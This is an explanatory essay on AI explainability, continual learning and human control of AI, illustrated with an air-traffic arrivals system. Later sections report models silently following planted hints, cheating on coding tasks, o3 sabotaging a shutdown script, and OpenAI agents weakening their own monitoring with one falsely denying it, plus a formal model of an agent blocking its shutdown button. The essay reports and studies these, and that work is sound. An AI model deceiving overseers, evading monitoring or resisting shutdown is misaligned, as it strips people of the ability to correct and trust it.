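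These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count an acknowledgement. Young's main figures come from one AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. He attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. There is solid evidence that models omit causes, but no single rate describes how often they do so.

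People who read only the final answer learn much less than those who also read the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 such cases. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of them, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

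Dhoot and colleagues tested whether models also hide their use of hints that take some work to decode. They gave eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, difficult science questions that each model could normally answer. A simple hint stated the wrong answer. A complex hint encoded it in an expression such as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C.

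The researchers measured how often a model silently followed a hint, minus how often it chose the same option with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but almost always disclosed that it had. The experiment cannot show whether models were unable to work out the complex hints silently or were less willing to follow them after spelling them out. Models also tended to write out their working for hints they could have decoded silently, but they might stop doing so if training penalised what they write.

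At the arrivals desk, this suggests that written reasoning would be more informative about a complicated plan for twenty aircraft than about a bias against one airline, because the plan takes many steps while the network can recognise an airline's name in a single pass. The source of the information matters too. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) tested 15 models with public weights and found that they acknowledged a user's preference less often when it was implicit or came through a tool's output. An agent that gets its traffic and weather data from other software receives most of its information through tool outputs.

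Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions in which one answer had to be yes and the other no. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, often reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It wrongly answered no to the second in 126 of 200 runs, in some cases reasoning that places on different continents cannot be compared this way.

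Such patterns appeared in 13.49% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini and in 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These rates are far lower than those in the hint experiments, mainly because they cover all questions, whereas the hint experiments cover only cases in which the hint changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards answering yes or no and then justify that answer, but they acknowledge that the order of the names might instead affect which facts a model recalls.

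*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint experiments, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also notes that a mention proves little, because a model may bring up the hint only while checking an answer it reached in another way. The objection is partly fair, because a short text has to leave most things out. But a controller most needs to know about a factor that reversed the answer, and if the reasoning omits it, she has nothing to correct.

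### Training models to report on themselves

Developers usually reward models for accurate statements about the world, not about themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt absent from training. They roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the transcript. Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. Weak readers predicted the model's behaviour better with the new explanations, but strong readers did worse because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

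*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a separate "observer" role to the model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the assistant's weights and answers questions about the assistant. The researchers trained it on questions whose answers they could check against what the assistant actually did. They also kept the assistant close to its original behaviour during training, because otherwise the observer might have learned to describe the assistant as it was before training. In one conversation, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it, but the observer correctly reported that the assistant had not run the code.

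The researchers compared methods by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing scores 0.5. The observer averaged 0.907 across tests for behaviours such as flattery, lying and cheating on coding tasks, compared with 0.828 for an outside model that read the transcripts and 0.776 for asking the assistant directly. The tests mostly measured whether the observer could tell that misbehaviour had happened, which is easier than explaining why it happened.

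It remains unclear whether a model has special access to its own workings. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations predicted their behaviour better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained one model on data about another. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports a large advantage, since two bigger models trained on the observer's data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But both scored well below the outside model that had no such training, so part of the gap may be due to training that suited them badly.

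### Yampolskiy's argument that full explanation is impossible

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that no method will ever fully explain an advanced AI. He holds that some of its decisions have no explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. His example is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that listed every fact and every weight would be accurate but useless, because it would be a copy of the network. An explanation that named only the two most important facts would be easy to follow, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

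Yampolskiy then compares explaining a decision with compressing a file so that it can be restored exactly. An explanation has to be shorter than the model and still keep everything relevant to the decision, and no method can shorten every file. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least one of the eight cannot have a shorter code of its own. He also treats an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was correct, such as a proof that a chess program's queen sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. Gödel showed that some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given formal system, and Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation. An accurate explanation, where one exists, may also be too long or difficult for any human to understand.

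Neither the compression argument nor the proof argument establishes the conclusion. The first shows that some strings cannot be shortened, but not that the reasons for a mortgage decision are among them. The second depends on an unusual idea of explanation, since a bank that cites an applicant's debts gives a reason without proving a theorem. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey, lists unexplainability as not proven. It notes that the argument equates explanation with proof and does not specify what an explanation's accuracy is measured against.

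A different problem is that, unless an explanation reproduces the whole computation, several simpler ones will fit the same decision, and the person checking cannot tell which is right. Brcic and Yampolskiy sketch a proof of this. A dishonest system could offer whichever explanation looks most innocent. Counterfactual tests reduce this danger, because explanations that fit the same decision about a flight often imply different decisions if the airline changes. They cannot remove it, because nobody can test every change.

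Suzuki and Wang have since proved a result close to Yampolskiy's claim. They show that four things cannot hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation people can understand, and complete faithfulness. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is

E[log PPL] + |e| ≥ E[C(Y|X)]

The first term measures the system's error in predicting the correct outputs, and |e| is the length of the explanation. The right side is the complexity of the environment, defined as the average length of the shortest program that produces the correct output Y from the input X. If the complexity is 10 million bits and the system's error accounts for 2 million, a completely faithful explanation needs at least 8 million bits, or about a million characters, which is more than anyone could keep in mind.

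This theorem concerns explanations that let a reader work out what the system would do on any input. Explaining one decision requires much less detail. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs, but that an explanation covering only a limited range of inputs can be far simpler and still accurate within that range. Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

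*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) had already proposed a lower standard: an explanation only has to be accurate enough for its user and situation. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) observes that people do not need relativity or quantum mechanics to predict where a ball will land. In the mortgage case, the bank might tell an applicant, "We would have approved the loan if your debts had been £5,000 lower." This leaves out 99 of the hundred facts, but the bank can check it by rerunning the application with that one change. If the network then approves the loan, the statement is true and easy to understand. Yampolskiy's trade-off is therefore between being comprehensible and being complete. The trade-off still matters for decisions that rest on thousands of small factors, where no short statement of this kind would be true.

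### What different people need from an explanation

How much an explanation can leave out depends on who it is for. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a member of a particular group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal.

A person affected by a decision needs to know which facts decided it so she can correct a mistake, change her circumstances or object. The mortgage applicant can do this with one true sentence about her debts. The airline in the arrivals example would want to know whether its name counted against its flights, the only thing the screen left out. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* also requires that users feel their question has been answered. But a plausible falsehood can satisfy them just as well, so their satisfaction is not evidence that an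 explanation is faithful.

An operator such as the air traffic controller has seconds to accept or override a proposal. She needs the one or two factors that would change the proposal, in terms she already uses, and a warning when the system is outside familiar conditions. A hundred scores or several pages of reasoning would not help her. She cannot run tests while aircraft are waiting, so someone else must check beforehand that the explanations on her screen are usually faithful.

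That job falls to the auditor, who has more time and needs much more access. She needs to know how often explanations fail and in which kinds of case, and she can learn little about this from one convincing explanation. So she must be able to rerun past decisions with altered inputs and read the model's reasoning as well as its answers. She also needs the exact inputs and model version behind each decision, because otherwise she would be testing a different system. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of one automated investigation at $1 to $2, so examining a thousand delays would cost $1,000 to $2,000.

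## How an AI system keeps learning after release

A system that keeps learning may have changed since it made the decision an auditor is examining. What has changed depends on where the system stores what it learns. As with the six-mile rule, this can be inside or outside the weights. In *Position*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) include notes, instructions, tools and code among the things outside the weights that can change. Researchers collectively call these the harness. Learning in either the weights or the harness can destroy what the system knew before.

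### Why learning one task damages another

A neural network has no separate compartment for each task. Imagine a tiny network with two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, that works out how many extra miles to leave behind the aircraft ahead:

extra gap = θ₁ × (heavy aircraft ahead) + θ₂ × (gusty wind)

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Task A consists of flights behind heavy aircraft in calm air, where the right answer is 1 mile. Training sets θ₁ to 1 and leaves θ₂ at 0, because none of the examples include wind.

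Task B consists of flights behind heavy aircraft in gusty wind, where the right answer is 3 miles. The network outputs 1, which is 2 miles short. Both conditions hold, so both brackets are 1, and a small change in either weight would change the output equally. The training algorithm therefore raises both weights by the same amount, to 2 and 1, and the network now gets task B right. But in calm air it now outputs 2 miles instead of 1, which is a very small case of catastrophic forgetting. The training included no examples from task A to reveal this mistake.

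Weights of 1 and 2 would have solved both tasks, but nothing steered the training towards them. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, built the best-known early remedy on this observation. Large networks have many settings that perform equally well, so there is probably a solution to task B close to the solution already found for task A. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, looks for it by adding a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

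L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

Here θ stands for all the weights and θ_i for one of them. L_B(θ) is the error on task B alone, and θ*_A,i is the value that weight i had after task A. F_i measures how much that weight mattered to task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The sum runs over all the weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that mattered more to task A.

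To find F_i, engineers measure how much a small change in the weight affects the probability the network gives to the correct outputs. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the formula as the average of (∂ log p(y|x, θ) / ∂θ_i)² over examples with input x and output y. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), just 200 examples were enough for a stable estimate on a standard set of images.

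In the two-weight network, F₁ is 1, and F₂ is 0 because θ₂ has no effect in calm air. If λ is 2, the penalty is (θ₁ − 1)². The table compares this penalty with no penalty and with one that protects both weights equally, with L_B as the squared error.

| Training on task B | θ₁ | θ₂ | Gap in gusty wind (should be 3) | Gap in calm air (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
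| No penalty | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Equal penalty on both weights | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, then to read them with the pixels shuffled, using a different fixed order for each new version of the task. Ordinary training made the network forget the earlier versions. Penalizing changes to all weights equally helped it remember more of the earlier versions but kept it from learning the new one properly, while elastic weight consolidation allowed both. They also trained a network on sets of ten Atari games, with a maximum total score of 10 for reaching human level on all of them. The total stayed below 1 without elastic weight consolidation, but with it the network learned several games.

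The example is easier than practice because F₂ is exactly zero. In a real network, many weights matter to several tasks, and each new task adds more constraints, so the weights can change less and less.

Even when nothing restricts how its weights change, a network can lose the ability to learn anything new after long training on one task after another. Engineers call this loss of plasticity. Some units end up outputting zero for every input, and the training algorithm cannot adjust a unit that has no effect on the error. Other weights may grow so large that an ordinary training step hardly changes them. The network can still do well on earlier tasks, so the problem may go unnoticed until it fails to learn a new one. One remedy is to reset a few of the least useful units from time to time.

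### Changing the weights in 2025 and 2026

The most obvious way to prevent forgetting is replay, which mixes examples of old tasks into the training for new ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered it impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store of examples would keep growing. Newer results suggest that the store can be small. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a method that replays the model's own answers. When one model with about 7 billion weights learned a series of tasks without replay, its scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.93 points. The average drop was only 0.65 points with a replay budget of 10%, and 2.29 points with a budget of 1%.

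Training a model on its own answers seems to reduce forgetting because those answers are close to what it already does. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning makes a model imitate somebody else's answers, even ones it was unlikely to give. Reinforcement learning rewards the better of the model's own attempts, which should change the model less. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that large pretrained robot models forgot little when they learned tasks one after another by reinforcement learning, and far more when they learned by supervised fine-tuning.

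But models trained with reinforcement learning can still forget catastrophically, as Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* when they used a more varied set of problems combining images and text. The usual safeguard limits how much a model's behaviour changes on the task it is currently learning, but the forgetting happens on earlier tasks. Their method limits the change on those earlier tasks without replaying old examples, and consistently reduced forgetting.

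Some of the gap between methods may also come from how researchers set them up. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than earlier papers found if engineers consider old abilities when choosing the training settings. When they chose settings only for the largest gain on the new task, forgetting was severe even with a newer method that trains on the model's own outputs. So it's too early to name a best method, and these results are harder to interpret because they don't come from the same test.

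Two experiments from late 2026 go further towards a model that updates its own weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a "sleep" method that Google Research published in October. While awake, the model holds new information in fast, temporary components. During sleep it takes no input, moves that information into previously unused parts of the network, and then trains on practice material it generates. The model learned a series of unfamiliar languages with almost no loss in the earlier ones. People still set the architecture and the training rules, and Google has presented the method as research rather than as part of a product.

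In the other experiment, an open model with 27 billion weights could edit those weights directly, without training. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In that series of eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another the way they would have to in a system that learns for years.

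### Learning outside the weights

Agents that work all day meet new tasks faster than engineers can retrain them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* that retraining a language model after every session would be far too expensive, and that fine-tuning it on a few recent sessions tends to weaken its general abilities. Many self-learning agents therefore rewrite the harness instead. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saves each new skill as a short program and reuses it later. Such changes cost little, take effect at once, and produce text or code that people can read.

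However, they do not eliminate forgetting. Chen and colleagues gave agents built on Gemini 3.6 Flash a series of tasks whose type changed without warning, and compared three ways of learning. ReasoningBank stores lessons as notes and retrieves the one most similar to the current task. GEPA rewrites a shared section of the instructions. Meta-Harness can edit the instructions, the notes and the controlling code.

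In one series of tasks, the agent first had to ask users for missing details. Later the users supplied every detail, and unnecessary questions counted against it. GEPA gained 15.5 percentage points on the first kind of task while practising it, then lost 13 of them while learning the second. ReasoningBank gained 12.5 points and then lost 8. Meta-Harness kept its gain on the first kind of task but finished 2 points below its starting level on the second. The weights never changed, but a new instruction can overwrite or contradict an old one, and a search for similar notes can retrieve the wrong note when two requests look alike.

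All three methods still finished 1.4 to 3.7 points ahead on average over the four series. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) points out that an average like this can hide the loss of a single ability. For the arrivals desk, a small overall gain would hardly make up for a system that had stopped asking about missing wind readings.

### How notes can make an agent worse

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gains from note-taking persist when conditions are less tidy. They used two methods, ReasoningBank and the older Agent Workflow Memory, which saves step-by-step routines from successful attempts. The agents ran on GPT-5-mini and did three sets of web tasks, such as finding products or managing customer records. After each task, the agents were told whether they had succeeded. The researchers ran every experiment three times, whereas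 earlier studies had usually reported a single run.

Results varied between runs even without a memory, and adding one increased the variation in 17 of 24 comparisons. On tasks involving the programming site GitLab, for example, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 to 7.8 percentage points. An early lucky or unlucky result changes the notes, which then affect everything that follows.

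The order of the tasks mattered even more. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks, the agent succeeded 54.8% of the time without a memory. With ReasoningBank and the standard order, it scored 1.5 points higher, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.23). When the researchers shuffled the tasks, it averaged 4.5 points lower than with no memory. The standard order happens to start with easier tasks, so the agent can collect sound lessons before it meets the hard ones, but users don't arrange their requests that way. On a second set of tasks, however, ReasoningBank stayed slightly ahead even when the researchers shuffled them.

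Ye and colleagues then read a sample of the notes and found that many came from unclear goals or missing information about the setting. In one task, a user with a jaw-clenching problem asked to see something that could help. The intended answer was a mouth guard from the shopping site. The agent advised seeing a dentist, failed the task, and saved a lesson about gathering patient details before giving medical guidance. Other notes recommended software interfaces that the agent couldn't reach because it could only use a browser.

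In the map tasks, when the map site was slow to load, the agent sometimes estimated a distance with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. A road route is usually longer than that, but the estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the method and used it more and more often. It could not learn from a success signal alone that it had been lucky.

When the agent wrote its notes, the researchers also gave it the scoring criteria, error messages from the website, and a clearer description of what it could do. This recovered 31% of the loss under shuffled orders, but the agent still did worse than with no memory. The cause of the remaining loss is unknown. I hesitate to apply the exact figures to the strongest current models because the main experiments used a small one, but a stronger model would not remove the ambiguity in the requests.

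### Testing each edit before keeping it

A self-written lesson may be only a guess, so an obvious safeguard is to test it before keeping it. In *GUARD*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for edits to the harness around a frozen model. The system has no access to the official answers. Before a task, it turns the instructions into a checklist, with items such as "the right recipient" or "no outdated rule applied", and afterwards it checks the result against the list. It separates requirements that an earlier edit has just broken from those the agent has never met, then proposes several new edits and tries them on the same tasks.

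GUARD keeps an edit only if the net rise in the average score exceeds the average harm, which means total gains must be more than twice total losses. Suppose an edit raises the scores on three of ten tasks by 20 points each and lowers one by 20. The average score rises by (60 − 20)/10 = 4 points and the average harm is 20/10 = 2 points, so the edit can pass. If only two tasks improved, both figures would be 2 and GUARD would reject the edit. GUARD can also narrow a harmful rule instead of rejecting it, for example by making it apply only under a stated condition.

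Without such a test, an agent that edits itself can end up worse than one that never does. Zhang and colleagues ran six versions of an agent on Gemini 4 through four series of changing tasks modelled on those of Chen and colleagues. The version that never edited itself scored 69.92%, while RRSI, which repeatedly rewrote its own harness, ended at 67.92%. GUARD reached 73.22%, and its average never fell from one stage to the next. That steadiness is more impressive than its final score, because its lead over GEPA, which scored 72.40%, amounts to about three tasks out of 360.

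In a second test, GUARD's reported result of 80.80% comes from the last of five versions that the researchers evaluated on the same 43 tasks. The five averaged 77.09%, which is probably a fairer estimate and is still above both the unedited agent (71.91%) and the best rival (74.52%). GUARD avoids forgetting partly by rejecting proposed changes, which also limits what it learns. The reported version accepted an edit at the first of three stages and rejected the changes proposed at the other two.

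GUARD's mathematical guarantee is also limited to its score on its own checklists for the tasks it uses to test an edit, where the score cannot fall. The checklists may omit something important, and later tasks may differ from the test tasks. An arrivals system could pass every check for wake spacing and still learn to handle fog badly if none of the test flights involved fog.

### What changes in today's systems, and what stays fixed

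Most current agents built on leading models keep the same weights between releases, but their notes, instructions and saved skills can change between sessions. A developer can improve the product by training a new version on recent data, but this is not self-learning in the full sense. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, require a loop that runs without continuous human supervision, with each round building on the last.

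Some companies retrain models based on how they are used. Inc. Russia describes Trajectory, a startup whose platform collects feedback on a deployed open model and automatically retrains the model on it. Its customers include Harvey, which uses the platform to teach models the subtleties of contract analysis. Trajectory's founders say people remain in control of the training, which matters because an update can weaken a model's safeguards as well as its skills.

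People also still design most of the learning process. Liu and van der Schaar observe that people usually choose the tasks, the learning method and the measure of success. Even Voyager, which picks its own next goal, uses the same learning procedure throughout. An arrivals system might write its own notes about crews that slow down early, but engineers would have decided when it writes notes and what counts as a good landing sequence.

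Learning after release is different from AI helping to build its successor, although people use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for both. Zhang and colleagues apply it to an agent that edits its own harness. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) uses it for models that help design the next generation of models. It notes that AI companies disagree about how much of that work must be automated for the term to apply.

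Anthropic published an estimate of its progress towards this in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic drew the figure from internal work records and found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. None of this research changes the copy of Claude that a customer is using. If the arrivals system ran on that copy, it would still space aircraft by the old rule until somebody updated its notes or its weights.

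## How people control what an AI system does

People control an AI system through four powers: setting its goal, checking a result before it takes effect, correcting the system, and stopping it. Updating the arrivals system's notes or weights is a form of correction. One person rarely holds all four powers. The controller can reject any landing order she dislikes but cannot retrain the network, and the engineer who can retrain it may be unavailable when two aircraft get too close.

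### Four powers

To set a goal, a person has to know what she wants and put it into words, and the system has to interpret them as she meant them. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. With each kind, the wording of the order matters less and the car decides more. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where that is safe. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at the gym without waiting for an order, because the passenger could use the exercise.

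Goal-setting fails when a system satisfies the wording of a goal in a way nobody intended. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting design turned the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Language models also find such shortcuts. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected more cheating on its software tasks by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. An arrivals system told to minimise total delay might hold one flight for an hour to save nineteen others four minutes each.

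For a person to check an AI system's work, the system must propose a result and wait. The person needs enough time to assess the result, the authority to reject it, and a standard to judge it by. The check becomes a formality if proposals arrive faster than she can assess them, or if they go wrong in ways she cannot see.

Correcting a system changes what it does from then on. To make a correction, someone has to know what went wrong and be able to change that part without disturbing the rest, which is easier with a line in a file than with a network's weights. Correction fails when an engineer misidentifies the cause, for example if she adjusts the wake spacing when the airline's name is causing the delays.

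Stopping an AI system requires less understanding of it than any other form of control. It still requires a switch that the system cannot disable, a person who notices the trouble in time, and a safe state to stop in. A chess program can stop safely at any move, but if a system spacing twenty aircraft on approach stops, an air traffic controller must be ready to take over immediately. She may be out of practice if the system has done the job for years. Yampolskiy quotes an older warning that societies could depend on machines so heavily that they could no longer risk turning them off.

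### Checking work that nobody can read

A person can check a result without understanding the system that produced it if the task comes with a solution criterion, a test that decides whether a proposed answer solves it. A short program could test the spacing in any landing order:

x_(i+1) − x_i ≥ s_i for every aircraft i

Here x_i is the distance of aircraft i from the runway, and s_i is the minimum gap behind it. The test works equally well whether a neural network, a person or a random process produced the order.

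Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the same idea applied to much harder problems. Anthropic worked with the verification company Theorem to have Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Reading them nonstop at one line a second would take almost six years.

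The software libraries that Anthropic checked already came with fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Such tests can miss an input that causes a failure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic turned the expected outcome of each test into a formal statement about the compiled program. Roughly, the statement is that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote a proof of each statement, and a separate program called Rocq checked it. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years and patched some of them.

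Rocq's kernel, the part that checks proofs, tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. It rejects a step that doesn't, however Claude arrived at it and however persuasive it looks. People therefore have to trust the kernel instead of Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* discusses the need to trust the kernel of Lean, a similar program. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

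Lean also checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof, which is about 17 million lines long, with Claude in November 2026. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who trusted the computer's check but did not yet understand why the hypothesis is true.

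Checking can also show people which parts of a program to review. When Google DeepMind verified the encryption code of the messaging app Signal, its AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean about the compiled program and flagged 1% of the codebase for human review, according to *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* in Tom's Hardware.

This kind of control applies to an AI system's output but not to the system itself. The proof about a library remains valid whatever Claude does next, but it is not evidence about Claude's next piece of work.

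### Where checking ends

A proof guarantees only what its statement covers. Anthropic's proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time on a simplified model of a particular processor and operating system. EconoTimes notes that the proofs do not rule out other bugs. A library could be proven never to crash and still return the wrong answer every time.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof checker cannot determine whether the formal model matches the real program or whether the specification matches what people want. In their example, an AI tool had to put the false claim "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" into formal language. The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45. The tool added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. If an AI writes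 both the statement and the proof, somebody still has to read the statement.

Often nobody has written the rules down. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs in which software broke a rule it was meant to follow. Claude Mythos 5 looked for them by trying to prove informally that the code was correct. It found all 21 when the researchers stated the rule, but only 8 when it had to infer the rule from the code. Newer models are better at inferring such rules. Using ordinary code review instead, Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs without help and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Somebody still has to confirm that an inferred rule is the one people wanted.

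Even a careful specification can leave gaps because, as Metz observes in *After reinventing maths, can AI fix software bugs?*, designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program. Most tasks have no such specification. The minimum gap between aircraft can be specified in one line, but nobody has a formula for the good workmanship that the Bluebird controllers found lacking, or for how long other flights should wait for a sick passenger. Nor is there a formula for a good diagnosis or legal brief. People have to judge such results themselves, and when they misjudge one, they have to rely on correcting or stopping the system afterwards.

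### Why a system might avoid being stopped

Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Soares and colleagues say a corrigible system has at least four properties. It tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps with them. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also preserves people's ability to correct it when it changes itself or creates other systems.

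A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and keeps that goal. A system that pursues a goal effectively therefore has a reason to avoid being stopped or changed, even if it has no fear of death.

Soares and colleagues analyse this with a model in which an agent acts, people then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. To put numbers on it, suppose the agent earns 10 points for finishing its job, and people press the button half the time. By giving up 1 of those points, the agent can interfere. It can block the button, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%, or provoke people into pressing it, which raises the chance to 90%. Its average score depends on how many points it gets for shutting down when people press the button:

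| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the agent gets 0 points for shutting down, it does best by blocking the button. If it gets 20, it does best by getting itself shut down, perhaps by causing harm until somebody reacts. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent does best by blocking the button when the reward for shutting down is low enough and by provoking a shutdown when the reward is high enough.

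A reward of 10 removes both incentives only because it exactly matches what the agent could get by carrying on. It also gives the agent no reason to use resources to repair a broken button. The researchers think penalties for deception are no better, because they give the agent a reason to look for tricks that the definition of deception misses. They also doubt that making the agent uncertain about its own goal is enough. None of the designs they examined met all their conditions, and they left the problem open.

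The model describes an agent that maximises a score. Developers train language models in several stages and for many purposes, and the trained models may not behave like such an agent. The argument is therefore a reason to test language models, but not a basis for predicting what they will do.

### Whether models accept shutdown and correction

In May 2025 the safety firm Palisade Research gave several models easy mathematics problems. It warned them that their machine might shut down before they finished, and told them to allow this. The Live Science article *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1. The other models, including ones from Google, xAI and Anthropic, always complied. Palisade suspected that training on mathematics and coding had rewarded the OpenAI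 models for getting round obstacles more than for following instructions. Those models are several generations old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones.

People need monitoring to know when to step in. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened its internal monitoring during ordinary coding work. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One later falsely denied it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) adds that nothing automatically stopped either run, and that OpenAI has since told its automated reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring.

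OpenAI does not yet have a satisfying explanation for why its agents disabled their own monitoring. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company considers "benign" over-persistence possible, meaning that the agents pursued their task too single-mindedly. The company is also developing tests for a more worrying possibility, a general tendency to evade monitoring. Two incidents are too few to establish which explanation is right or how common the behaviour is, but they do show that current models sometimes fall short of corrigibility, which includes being honest with the people in charge and keeping safety measures intact. If the arrivals system switched off an alarm, the controller would be in an equally bad position whether the system did so to work faster or to hide something.

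### Yampolskiy's case that full control is impossible

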